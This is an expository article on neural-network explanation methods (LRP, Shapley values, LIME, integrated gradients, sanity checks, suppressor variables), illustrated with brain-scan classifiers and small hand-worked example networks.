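Here a_j is an activation, and w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Another rule passes back twice the relevance along excitatory connections and subtracts the relevance once along inhibitory ones, so evidence against the class gets a negative score.

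A network could compute the example as 10·max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 10·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). For this patient, the two units have activations of 1.5 and 0.5. The second has a negative weight, so the first gets all 10 points of relevance and divides them 6.7 to 3.3 between the two inputs, which is the same split that integrated gradients gives.

But another network could compute 10 − 10·max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which gives every possible patient the same score as the first network does. For this patient, the second network's only unit is off and the 10 comes entirely from the constant, so neither side of the brain receives any relevance.

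LRP therefore violates what Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input get the same explanation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, among the methods that satisfy it. The violation matters if the neurologist wants to know which parts of the scan affect the output. Montavon and colleagues recommend training networks with constants of zero or below, which would rule out the second network, but the neurologist may have to explain a network that someone else has already trained.

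### Taking parts away

The remaining methods need only the network's outputs. Occlusion masks one part of the input and uses the drop in the score as that part's relevance:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where x_{∖i} is the input without part i. If the patient had no shrinkage on the left, the score would be 5, so the left side gets 5. Without shrinkage on the right it would still be 10, so the right side gets nothing.

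Shapley values, which come from game theory, also consider what happens when other parts are missing. The value for feature i is

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where d is the number of features, S is any set of features without i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S keep their actual values. This equals the average amount that feature i adds to the score over all possible orders of adding the features. If the left side comes first, it adds 10 and the right adds nothing. If the right side comes first, each adds 5. The averages are 7.5 and 2.5.

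Calculating exact Shapley values for d input features takes 2^d runs of the network, which is about a million for 20 regions and impossible for ten million voxels. Practical versions such as KernelSHAP group the voxels into regions and sample only some of the combinations.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many copies of the input with random parts removed and fits a weighted sum to the network's scores for them:

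$$\min_{w_0,w}\; \sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Each z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts remain, x_z is the resulting copy, and π(z) makes copies closer to the original count more. The weight w_i is the relevance of part i. In practice, LIME also limits the number of parts that can have a nonzero weight.

The patient has only four copies. The copy with both sides scores 10, the one with only the left scores 10, the one with only the right scores 5, and the one with neither scores 0. If all four count equally, LIME gives 7.5 for the left side and 2.5 for the right, which are the Shapley values. If the most distant copy, the one with neither side, gets no weight, LIME gives 5 and 0, which are the occlusion scores. The user decides how quickly π falls with distance, and in this example that setting moves LIME's results from the first pair to the second.

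| Method | Question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | What would a small change do to the score? | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | Which features are present and still affect the score? | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | How does the score build up as all features move from the reference to their actual values? | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| LRP, first network | Where does the score end up if each unit passes it to whatever excited that unit? | 6.7 | 3.3 |
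| LRP, second network | The same | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | How far would the score fall if only this part were missing? | 5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | How much does this part add on average, over all orders of adding the parts? | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| LIME, all copies equal | Which weighted sum best imitates the score on altered copies? | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| LIME, close copies only | The same | 5 | 0 |

Readers can easily mistake one row for the answer to another row's question. Integrated gradients attributes a third of the score to the right side, although removing the shrinkage there would change nothing. Attributions that add up to the score therefore do not necessarily predict the effect of changing the input. Bilodeau and colleagues have proved a more general form of this limit.

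### Removing the most relevant pixels

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a real network relies on, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. In the most common test, pixel flipping, a program removes the feature with the highest relevance, records the new score, and repeats until no features are left. If the heatmap highlights the right features, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. Montavon and colleagues blackened 4 × 4 patches of handwritten digits, and the score fell faster with LRP than with squared gradients or a simple Taylor decomposition.

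Pixel flipping uses only the order of the features. In the example, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all rank the left side first, so the test can't distinguish scores of 6.7 and 3.3 from scores of 5 and 0. Montavon and colleagues also suggest using pixel flipping to choose among LRP's rules. A team that does this needs a different test to show that the chosen rule is faithful.

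A more serious problem is that removal creates unnatural images. Black patches suit handwritten digits, which are white on black, but no brain scan in the training data has a black square in the middle. If the score falls, the network may have lost important evidence or may be reacting to the square. Tinauer and colleagues' Alzheimer's classifier relied on sharp outlines, and a black square adds new ones. Montavon and colleagues therefore advise keeping the altered images as close to real data as possible. Blurring a patch is one way to make the change less abrupt.

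Hooker and colleagues proposed another solution, called remove and retrain. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, researchers remove the pixels that the heatmaps mark as most relevant from the training images and train new classifiers on what remains, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. If the heatmaps had found the important pixels, the new classifiers should do much worse. But they are different networks from the one the heatmaps explained. If the left and right sides of the brain carry the same information, a new classifier can learn from the right side when the left is gone, so we can learn little from its accuracy about which side the original used.

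### Does the heatmap depend on what the network learned?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more basic requirement, that the heatmap should change if someone replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. A method that produces the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one can't help anyone find errors in what the network learned.

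"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of an image classifier, Inception v3, in 17 steps, from the output back to the first layer. It also tested smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. Gradient and GradCAM heatmaps changed. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, hardly changed even when no learned weights were left. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any classifier. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a heatmap may assume that the network recognized the bird.

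Gradient × input and integrated gradients had mixed results. The bird remained visible after many layers had become random, and the heatmaps stayed similar to the originals if the team ignored the signs of the values. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began. Gradient × input multiplies by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies by the input's difference from the reference, so the outline of the picture appears in the heatmap whatever the weights are.

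In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorized over 95 percent of the wrong labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM heatmaps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for its class, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, many attributions changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained.

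Farahani and colleagues report these results differently. In their table, gradient × input and integrated gradients are the only methods that pass the test with shuffled labels, which contradicts the original paper's findings on gradients and GradCAM. For the test with random weights, it lists all methods except gradients and GradCAM as failing, which leaves out the mixed results. A reader who relied on the table might reject plain gradients for a failure that Adebayo and colleagues did not find.

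### What the randomization tests miss

Later work has shown that a method can fail these tests for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from one of two groups. With both guided backpropagation and plain gradients, heatmaps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while heatmaps for a random network highlighted both photographs. They conclude that guided backpropagation does depend on the network, and that comparing heatmaps from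 trained and random networks is too weak a test to choose between the two methods. Their evidence is mostly example pictures, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that a method never responds to the weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified a different problem, with the way researchers measure change. A common measure, structural similarity, multiplies several terms, one of which is

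$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

for heatmaps A and B. σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the heatmaps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and the similarity is very low. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

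Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should not change completely when a network's later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, whether their weights are learned or random. When the team randomized the later layers of one network, lakes, grass and skin stayed irrelevant in LRP heatmaps. In another network, with skip connections, randomizing a layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should stay similar too.

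In tests that covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the important parts better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This nearly reverses the ranking from the randomization tests. Several of the researchers helped develop LRP, so they had an interest in this result, but their argument about noise can be checked from the formula alone.

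A method can also be modified so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all classes and sets to zero any pixel that does not favor the chosen class over the others. With this change, both gradient × input and LRP passed.

The tests remain in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomizing the weights of a new image classifier changed its heatmaps. This shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but they could depend on them in a misleading way, so the result is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the heatmaps show what the model really sees.

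### Changing the numbers without changing the answer

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the opposite requirement, that a heatmap should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images by adjusting the constants in the first layer to compensate. The second network has the same weights as the first and gives the same answer for every digit.

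For instance, a unit with weight 2 and a pixel value of 0.5 has an activation of 1. Shifting the pixel to −0.5 and adding a constant of 2 keeps the activation at 1, but gradient × input changes from 2 × 0.5 = 1 to 2 × (−0.5) = −1.

Raw gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for both networks, while gradient × input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients passed when the reference was the darkest value in the data and failed when it was zero. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard to every image instead of a single number, and integrated gradients failed with both references. They also constructed a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

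The failures of integrated gradients come more from the reference than from the method. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so the two heatmaps compare the input with different references. Shifting the reference along with the data leaves x − x̄, and therefore the heatmap, unchanged. This requires knowing how the data was prepared, and a neurologist who downloads a finished network may not know what zero stands for.

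Raw gradients and guided backpropagation passed this test unconditionally because they do not multiply by the input. Taylor decomposition and integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the reference and the type of shift. Farahani and colleagues incorrectly write that only these two passed.

### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who explain models at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One described two explanations of a rejected loan application that disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy had counted toward the rejection or against it.

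The team then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. One measure was the share of features that appeared in both methods' top k:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

One study compared feature-relevance methods by their top five features on a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, which has only seven features. Two lists of five chosen at random would share 71 percent of their features on average, so high overlap is little evidence that the methods agree. Stricter measures showed more disagreement. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants.

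Among the gradient-based methods, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad on the tabular data, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure what would change the score, while the other two measure contributions relative to a reference, so much of the disagreement may come from comparing answers to different questions. For example, a bankruptcy could have contributed to a rejection even if a slightly different bankruptcy record would push the score the other way.

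How researchers divide the input also affects how closely methods agree. On photographs split into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. When integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, their correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen people, most of them experienced with such methods, and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the answers, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to decide. When KernelSHAP was one of the conflicting methods, they chose it two thirds of the time.

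*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods explain it similarly. This would spare users some confusion, but similar explanations can all be wrong, and the training changes the model. The neurologist could instead decide what she wants to know before she looks at any heatmap, and ignore methods that don't address that question.

### Words instead of pixels

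Most of these tests began with images. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the randomization tests on text in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, they found that conclusions from images did not transfer directly. Krishna and colleagues found severe disagreement among explanation methods applied to a news classifier. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the 11 top words appeared at the same rank in both lists.

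Words have no obvious equivalent of a black pixel. The usual reference input sets the numbers that represent each word to zero, and pixel flipping removes words from text in the same way. But a list of zeros doesn't represent any word, so the network may respond to it unpredictably. Deleting the word avoids this problem but can leave an ungrammatical sentence.

With a language model, the user must also choose which output to explain. In the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the words that raise the score for "Austin" may also raise the scores for many other cities. Subtracting the score for "Sacramento" from the score for "Austin" narrows the question to why "Austin" scores higher than another state capital, and "Dallas" should then matter more than "capital".

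Barez and colleagues note that researchers have debated since 2019 whether a transformer's attention weights are enough to explain the model, and compare this debate to the one about heatmaps. Relevance calculations are now also used inside language models. For example, the edges of the attribution graphs for Claude are computed by applying gradient × input to internal features.

### A panda in the corner

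In *On the Similarity of Deep Learning Representations Across Didactic and Adversarial Examples*, Douglas and Farahani (2020) examined how the flaws of real brain scans affect relevance methods. They used 1,000 MRI scans, 500 from people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 500 from typically developing adolescents. From each scan they took slices through the amygdala and the caudate, two structures deep in the brain that they expected to differ between the groups. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network to tell the groups apart.

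The study also tested the effect of adding three kinds of random noise to the images, including Rician noise, which is common in MRI. Moderate noise in all the images had little effect on accuracy. But when only some images were noisy, as might happen when hospitals with different scanners pool their data, accuracy rose and fell as the share of noisy images changed, in a pattern the study calls a "w-curve".

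Two researchers made heatmaps with LRP and LIME for the original and the noisy images, and compared the heatmaps using structural similarity. LRP's heatmaps were more stable than LIME's. In a later review that both researchers co-wrote, Farahani and colleagues summarized this as the superiority of methods like LRP "over the others", but the experiment compared only two methods, and only on stability.

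A stable heatmap can still be wrong. A program that drew the same circle on every scan would be stable regardless of what the network used. A faithful heatmap should change if noise hides one piece of evidence and the network switches to another, even if the network's answer stays the same.

LIME may also seem unstable because it removes parts of the scan at random, so two runs on the same scan can differ even without scanner noise. This randomness lowers the structural similarity between runs, which counts against LIME here but would have helped it in the randomization tests, where low similarity counts as success.

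Douglas and Farahani also added a small picture of a panda to every scan, outside the brain. It was in the upper right corner for people with ADHD and in the upper left for everyone else, so its position was enough to classify every scan correctly. Yet both LRP and LIME assigned significant relevance to the brain. Douglas and Farahani take this as a sign that the network did not rely on the panda alone.

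That may be right, because the brain slices carry some information about ADHD, and training does not force a network to ignore weak evidence when it has strong evidence. The network might also use brain voxels that carry no information about ADHD to cancel out differences in brightness between scans, which would make those voxels suppressor variables.

But the heatmaps could also be wrong. Common versions of LRP pass more relevance to inputs with larger values, and the brain is bright while most of the background is black. The brain might therefore show up in the heatmap just because it is in the picture, much like the bird that stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network. LIME could be wrong for a different reason. It fits its weights to a limited number of randomly altered copies of the image, so a region that doesn't matter can still get some weight by chance.

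The heatmaps alone can't show whether the network used the brain, even though both methods agree. Douglas and Farahani knew which signal was sufficient, but not which signals the network used. They could have found out by putting the panda from one group on scans from the other, much as the Clever Hans team pasted the photographer's tag onto a sports car. If the scores depended only on which corner the panda was in, the relevance on the brain would be a mistake. If the scores also changed from one brain to another, the network would be using the brain, and the size of those changes would show how much.

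## What do the three explanations say about one small network?

Douglas and Farahani planted a signal in their scans but could not see what else their network used. We can see everything a network does if it is small enough to work through by hand, so we invented one to check how much each kind of explanation reveals.

Suppose the neurologist wants a network that detects shrinkage on exactly one side of the brain. The input x₁ is 1 if the left side has shrunk and 0 if it hasn't, and x₂ is the same for the right. The score should be 1 for one-sided shrinkage and 0 otherwise, a function that logicians call "exclusive or". Network A computes

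$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1.5),\qquad f_A=h_1-4h_2$$

and network B computes

$$f_B=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

If only the left side has shrunk, A's units output 1 and 0, so its score is 1. If both sides have shrunk, they output 2 and 0.5, and the score is 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. In B, each unit responds when one particular side has shrunk more than the other, so both output 0 when the sides match.

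### Counting or comparing

A's first unit counts the shrunken sides, and its second unit cancels the count when it gets too high. B compares the two sides and never counts anything. Ablating one unit of each network makes the difference visible:

| Input | A | A without h₂ | B | B without its second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
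| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The damaged A fails on patients with shrinkage on both sides, and the damaged B fails on patients with shrinkage on the right. No amount of testing on the four kinds of patient could tell the intact networks apart, but inspecting their units can. When both sides have shrunk, A's first unit outputs 2, while both of B's units output 0.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyze a noisy version of this problem in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. One of their two networks has feedback among its units and the other is a simple chain, but both respond to the input in the same way at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay therefore cannot distinguish the two. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

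Ordinary training also produces networks that behave alike but differ inside. For example, He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, a task that extends exclusive or to longer inputs. All 30 reached perfect accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of units in each network that carries the answer. A set passed if replacing its activations with those from another sequence made the output match the answer for that sequence more than 90 percent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

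The team found similar variation in Pythia-160m, a small language model whose developers released ten training runs that differ only in their random starting point. On a task where the model picks which of two named people completes a sentence, all ten were 91 to 99 percent accurate. One attention head carried the answer in two of the runs, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the team found had five heads. Within the run they followed most closely, the number went from one head to five while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent.

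These counts don't prove that the networks use different algorithms. Three heads might share a job that one head does in another network, and a very small change can move a set across the 90 percent line. Sharing might account for all of the variation, but small changes near the line can't, since the best single head carried the answer on 99.4 percent of prompts in one run and 23.6 percent in another.

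Even someone who can see every weight may find several mechanisms that fit the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of three units to compute exclusive or. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute the function perfectly alone, and on average they could read the units in each part as logic gates in about 536 ways. A and B are easier to explain because removing any one of the four units makes at least one answer wrong.

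### The best-scoring patient

The inputs can now take any value between 0 and 1, so 0.5 means moderate shrinkage. We search for each network's archetype with a penalty of 0.1‖x‖².

A's score rises with total shrinkage up to 1.5 and then falls three times as fast. Every input with a total of 1.5 gets the top score, and the penalty selects the most even split, (0.75, 0.75), as the archetype. Its score is 1.5, although no real member of the class scores above 1. The class is one-sided shrinkage, but the archetype has severe shrinkage that is equal on both sides. It lies 0.35 from (1, 1), which isn't in the class, and 0.79 from the nearest member.

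B has two archetypes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the search finds one or the other depending on which side is ahead at the start. B gives A's archetype a score of 0.

The search correctly found that A gives its highest score to (0.75, 0.75). The neurologist should want to know about this flaw if she expects patients with partial shrinkage on both sides. It won't affect any patients if their inputs are all exactly 0 or 1.

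The penalty matters less here than it did for the one-measurement classifier. Any λ between 0 and 0.5 gives the same archetypes. At λ = 1, A's archetype moves to (0.5, 0.5) and B's move to (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). A strong prior would matter much more. If it allowed only the four patterns in the data, the search would return (1, 0) and (0, 1) for both networks. Picking the real patients with the highest scores would give the same result. Both approaches avoid the strange picture, but they also hide the difference between A and B.

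In large networks, too, archetypes can change while behavior on real data stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues, who also ran the donut experiment, added units to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that stayed at zero for every training image but became active during activation maximization. The added units made the synthetic images for all 512 units in a layer look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. The method works because synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than real ones do, just as (0.75, 0.75) gets a higher score from A than any real patient does.

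### Who gets the credit

We first measure relevance with Shapley values, using a brain with no shrinkage, (0, 0), as the reference. For a patient with shrinkage on the left, the Shapley values in both networks are 1 for the left side and 0 for the right.

Any network that classifies the four inputs in the table above correctly must get the same relevance scores under Baseline Shapley, whatever it computes internally and wherever its archetype lies. In this version of Shapley values, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) describe in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, an absent feature takes its value from the reference. The calculation therefore runs the network only on mixtures of the patient and the reference, and with on-off inputs, every mixture is one of those four inputs.

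If both sides have shrunk, each gets a relevance of 0, because it adds 1 to the score when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, which averages to 0. Yet both sides matter, because the score would be 1 if only one side had shrunk.

A patient with no shrinkage also gets two zeros, so these scores can't distinguish a brain where nothing happened from one where two effects cancelled. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations: Axiomatic Feature Interactions for Deep Networks*, found the same problem when they applied integrated gradients to an exclusive-or network. They propose scoring pairs of features as well. For two on-off inputs, a simple interaction score is

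$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)=-2$$

Each side alone adds 1, and having both subtracts 2. This explains the cancellation, but the result is −2 for A and for B because it depends on the same four scores.

Changing the reference changes the explanation of the same patient:

| Patient | Reference | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | no shrinkage | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | shrinkage on both sides | 0 | 1 |
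| (1, 0) | average over all four inputs | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | no shrinkage | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | average over all four inputs | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Compared with someone whose brain has shrunk on both sides, the patient in the second row stands out for having a healthy right side, so the right side gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write of a similar example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "both answers are valid relative to their baselines".

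Averaging over references at least shows that both sides matter when both have shrunk. But the values in the table depend on treating all four patterns as equally common, and they would change in a clinic where most patients had no shrinkage. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference.

Some relevance methods give A and B different scores. For a patient in whom both sides have shrunk, gradient × input gives each side a score of −3 in A. These add up to −6, although A's output is 0. In this region A's output is 6 − 3(x₁ + x₂), and the method leaves out the 6, which comes from the constant −1.5 in A's second unit. B has no constants, and its scores for this patient are 0 and 0 under the usual convention that a unit exactly at zero has a gradient of zero.

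Integrated gradients can also distinguish the networks. If the input is a patient with shrinkage on the left and the reference is one with shrinkage on the right, the left and right sides get relevance scores of 1 and −1 in A, but 0 and 0 in B. The scores differ because the path between the two patients includes inputs where the networks disagree, such as (0.5, 0.5), where A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

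This tells the neurologist that A and B are different networks, but she couldn't tell from 1 and −1 that A counts. Relevance scores for the units inside a network have the same limitation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two. Both get 7 and contribute equally to the total of 14, so integrated gradients gives them the same value, even though they add different inputs. The paper doesn't count this as a flaw in integrated gradients, since a single number per unit can't show how the parts fit together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan likewise acknowledge at the end of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they have not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network".

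### Working backward from the answers

Everything above follows from the formulas for A and B once a penalty and a reference are chosen. But A and B have the same scores, best real examples and Shapley values on all four inputs, so no one could tell from these that their mechanisms and archetypes differ.

More data would help with the archetypes. Someone who tested (0.75, 0.75) would see at once that the networks disagree. But two networks can agree on every possible input and still compute their answers differently. Consider network C:

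$$f_C=2\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,\,x_2)-\max(0,\,x_1)$$

C gives the same score as B for every input between 0 and 1, so it has the same archetypes and the same relevance scores under Shapley values or integrated gradients. But C has three units instead of two, and removing the first unit gives scores of 0, −1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs, which no ablation of B does.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a less artificial case, comparing two networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its color. Both draw the same picture of a skull, which is a complete record of what each network does because it contains the output for every input. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks without a fixed target, and the other was trained in the standard way to reproduce the picture.

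The inputs are positions in a picture, so the team could also draw each unit's activation as an image. The evolved network had built the skull from well-organized parts, while the trained one had split related information into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated features together. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits their ability to generalize. This is still a hypothesis, because their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture.

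To derive A's archetype from its mechanism, the neurologist needs the exact threshold as well as a description in words. "A counts the shrunken sides and cancels the count when it gets too high" is a correct mechanistic explanation, and the ablation supports it, but it also fits many other networks. If we replace the 1.5 in A with any threshold t between 1 and 2, and the 4 with 2/(2 − t), the new network still counts, cancels and classifies all four inputs correctly. However, its archetype is (t/2, t/2), with a score of t. If t is 1.9, the archetype is (0.95, 0.95), which is almost the same as a patient with full shrinkage on both sides.

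For A, that means knowing seven nonzero numbers. Accounts this complete are rare even for slightly larger networks. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, is a collection of small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and constants). The largest network the center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. *AlgZoo* argues that researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with "partially understanding incredibly complex models".

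The account of how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin is a partial explanation of this kind. Researchers used it to predict correctly what would happen when they swapped Texas for California, but nobody could use it to work out which prompt would give "Austin" the highest possible score, or how much each word of a new prompt would contribute to the score. A program could compute the relevance scores from the model's weights and search for the highest-scoring prompt without anyone understanding the mechanism.

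## Does an explanation of the model show what is true of the data?

A neurologist may care less about a network than about the disease it detects. If a network can recognize Alzheimer's disease, an explanation of the network might reveal signs of the disease that doctors have missed. Farahani and colleagues hope for such discoveries, and give the example of radiologists who looked for prognostic information only at a tumor's borders until researchers using deep learning and texture analysis found it inside the tumor too.

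Some conclusions of this kind need no explanation of the model. If a network is given only the inside of tumors and predicts the outcomes of new patients better than chance, the inside must contain information about the outcome, however the network works. Conclusions are harder to draw when a network is given the whole scan and someone uses an explanation to locate the information, because networks also rely on parts of a scan that carry no information about the disease by themselves.

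### Weights and patterns

Suppose a model receives two measurements of each person. The first, x₁, is how much smaller than average the person's hippocampus is, a structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The second, x₂, is how much smaller than average the person's head is. Let s be 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, with equal numbers of each. People with small heads also tend to have small hippocampi, so let d be the effect of head size, which has variance 1 and is unrelated to the disease:

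$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Head size alone carries no information about the disease. If d is normally distributed, the hippocampus alone gives the right diagnosis for 84 percent of people. But x₁ − x₂ equals s, which gives the right diagnosis every time. The best model therefore has weights of 1 and −1, so head size counts as much as the hippocampus. Head size is a suppressor variable here, meaning that it helps the model only by cancelling noise in another input.

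The arithmetic comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where the inputs are two recording channels and the noise is something like a heartbeat. They distinguish a backward model, which estimates the signal from the data, from a forward model, which describes how the signal appears in the data:

$$\hat{s} = w^\top x \quad\text{(backward)}, \qquad x = a\,\hat{s} + \varepsilon \quad\text{(forward)}$$

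The weights w show how to combine the inputs to recover the signal. The pattern a shows how strongly the signal is present in each input, and ε is everything else. If ε is uncorrelated with ŝ, the covariance between x and ŝ is a times the variance of ŝ. It is also Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, because ŝ is wᵀx. Setting the two equal gives the conversion formula:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

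For several signals at once, the formula becomes A = ΣₓWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, with one column of A and W per signal. In the example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, their covariance is 1, and ŝ has variance 1, so

$$a = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern correctly shows that the disease affects the hippocampus and not the head. Weights can be even more misleading, as in another example where the uninformative input gets twice the weight of the informative one.

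If the inputs are uncorrelated, the conversion only rescales each weight, so any input with a nonzero weight contains the signal. Haufe and colleagues say the inputs are hardly ever uncorrelated in brain data. Forcing most weights to zero doesn't help, because the few that remain may belong to suppressors.

In a simulation of 100 datasets with 64 channels each, a strong distractor partly overlapped a weak signal. The weights of three classifiers correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, and all three classifiers put large weights where there was only the distractor. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

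However, computing the covariance between each channel and the class worked just as well. For ordinary least-squares regression, the two calculations give the same result. A scientist who knows which scans belong to patients can therefore often find the pattern without training a model.

The conversion is more useful when the signal has no labels. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the brain's alpha rhythm from scalp recordings of a resting person. A single electrical source in the brain could account almost perfectly for each component's pattern (correlations of at least 0.96), but much less well for its weights (0.27 to 0.56).

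A pattern's accuracy still depends on the model's estimate of the signal, ŝ, because any noise left in ŝ also appears in the pattern. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight channels that reflect the other.

### How relevance methods treat head size

A patient with an average hippocampus and a large head has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. The model gives a score of 1, which is correct because an average hippocampus is small for a head of that size. The table shows how several methods explain this score, using an average person as the reference.

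| Method | Hippocampus | Head size |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, missing input set to the reference | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, missing input estimated from the other | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

A neurologist who saw the second row might conclude that a large head is a sign of Alzheimer's disease.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version of the problem, in which the noise in the two inputs may be only partly correlated. If there is any correlation, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, standard LRP and the usual forms of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. The methods that give it a score of zero all use the statistics of the data as well as the model.

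Two kinds of plot show the difference. An M-plot shows the model's average score among people who have a given head size. In the example, the average is zero at every head size, because people with small heads also have small hippocampi and the two effects cancel. A partial dependence plot instead assigns everyone the same head size and leaves their hippocampi as they are. The average score then changes steadily with head size, which makes head size look important. This second plot includes many combinations of head size and hippocampus size that are rare in real people.

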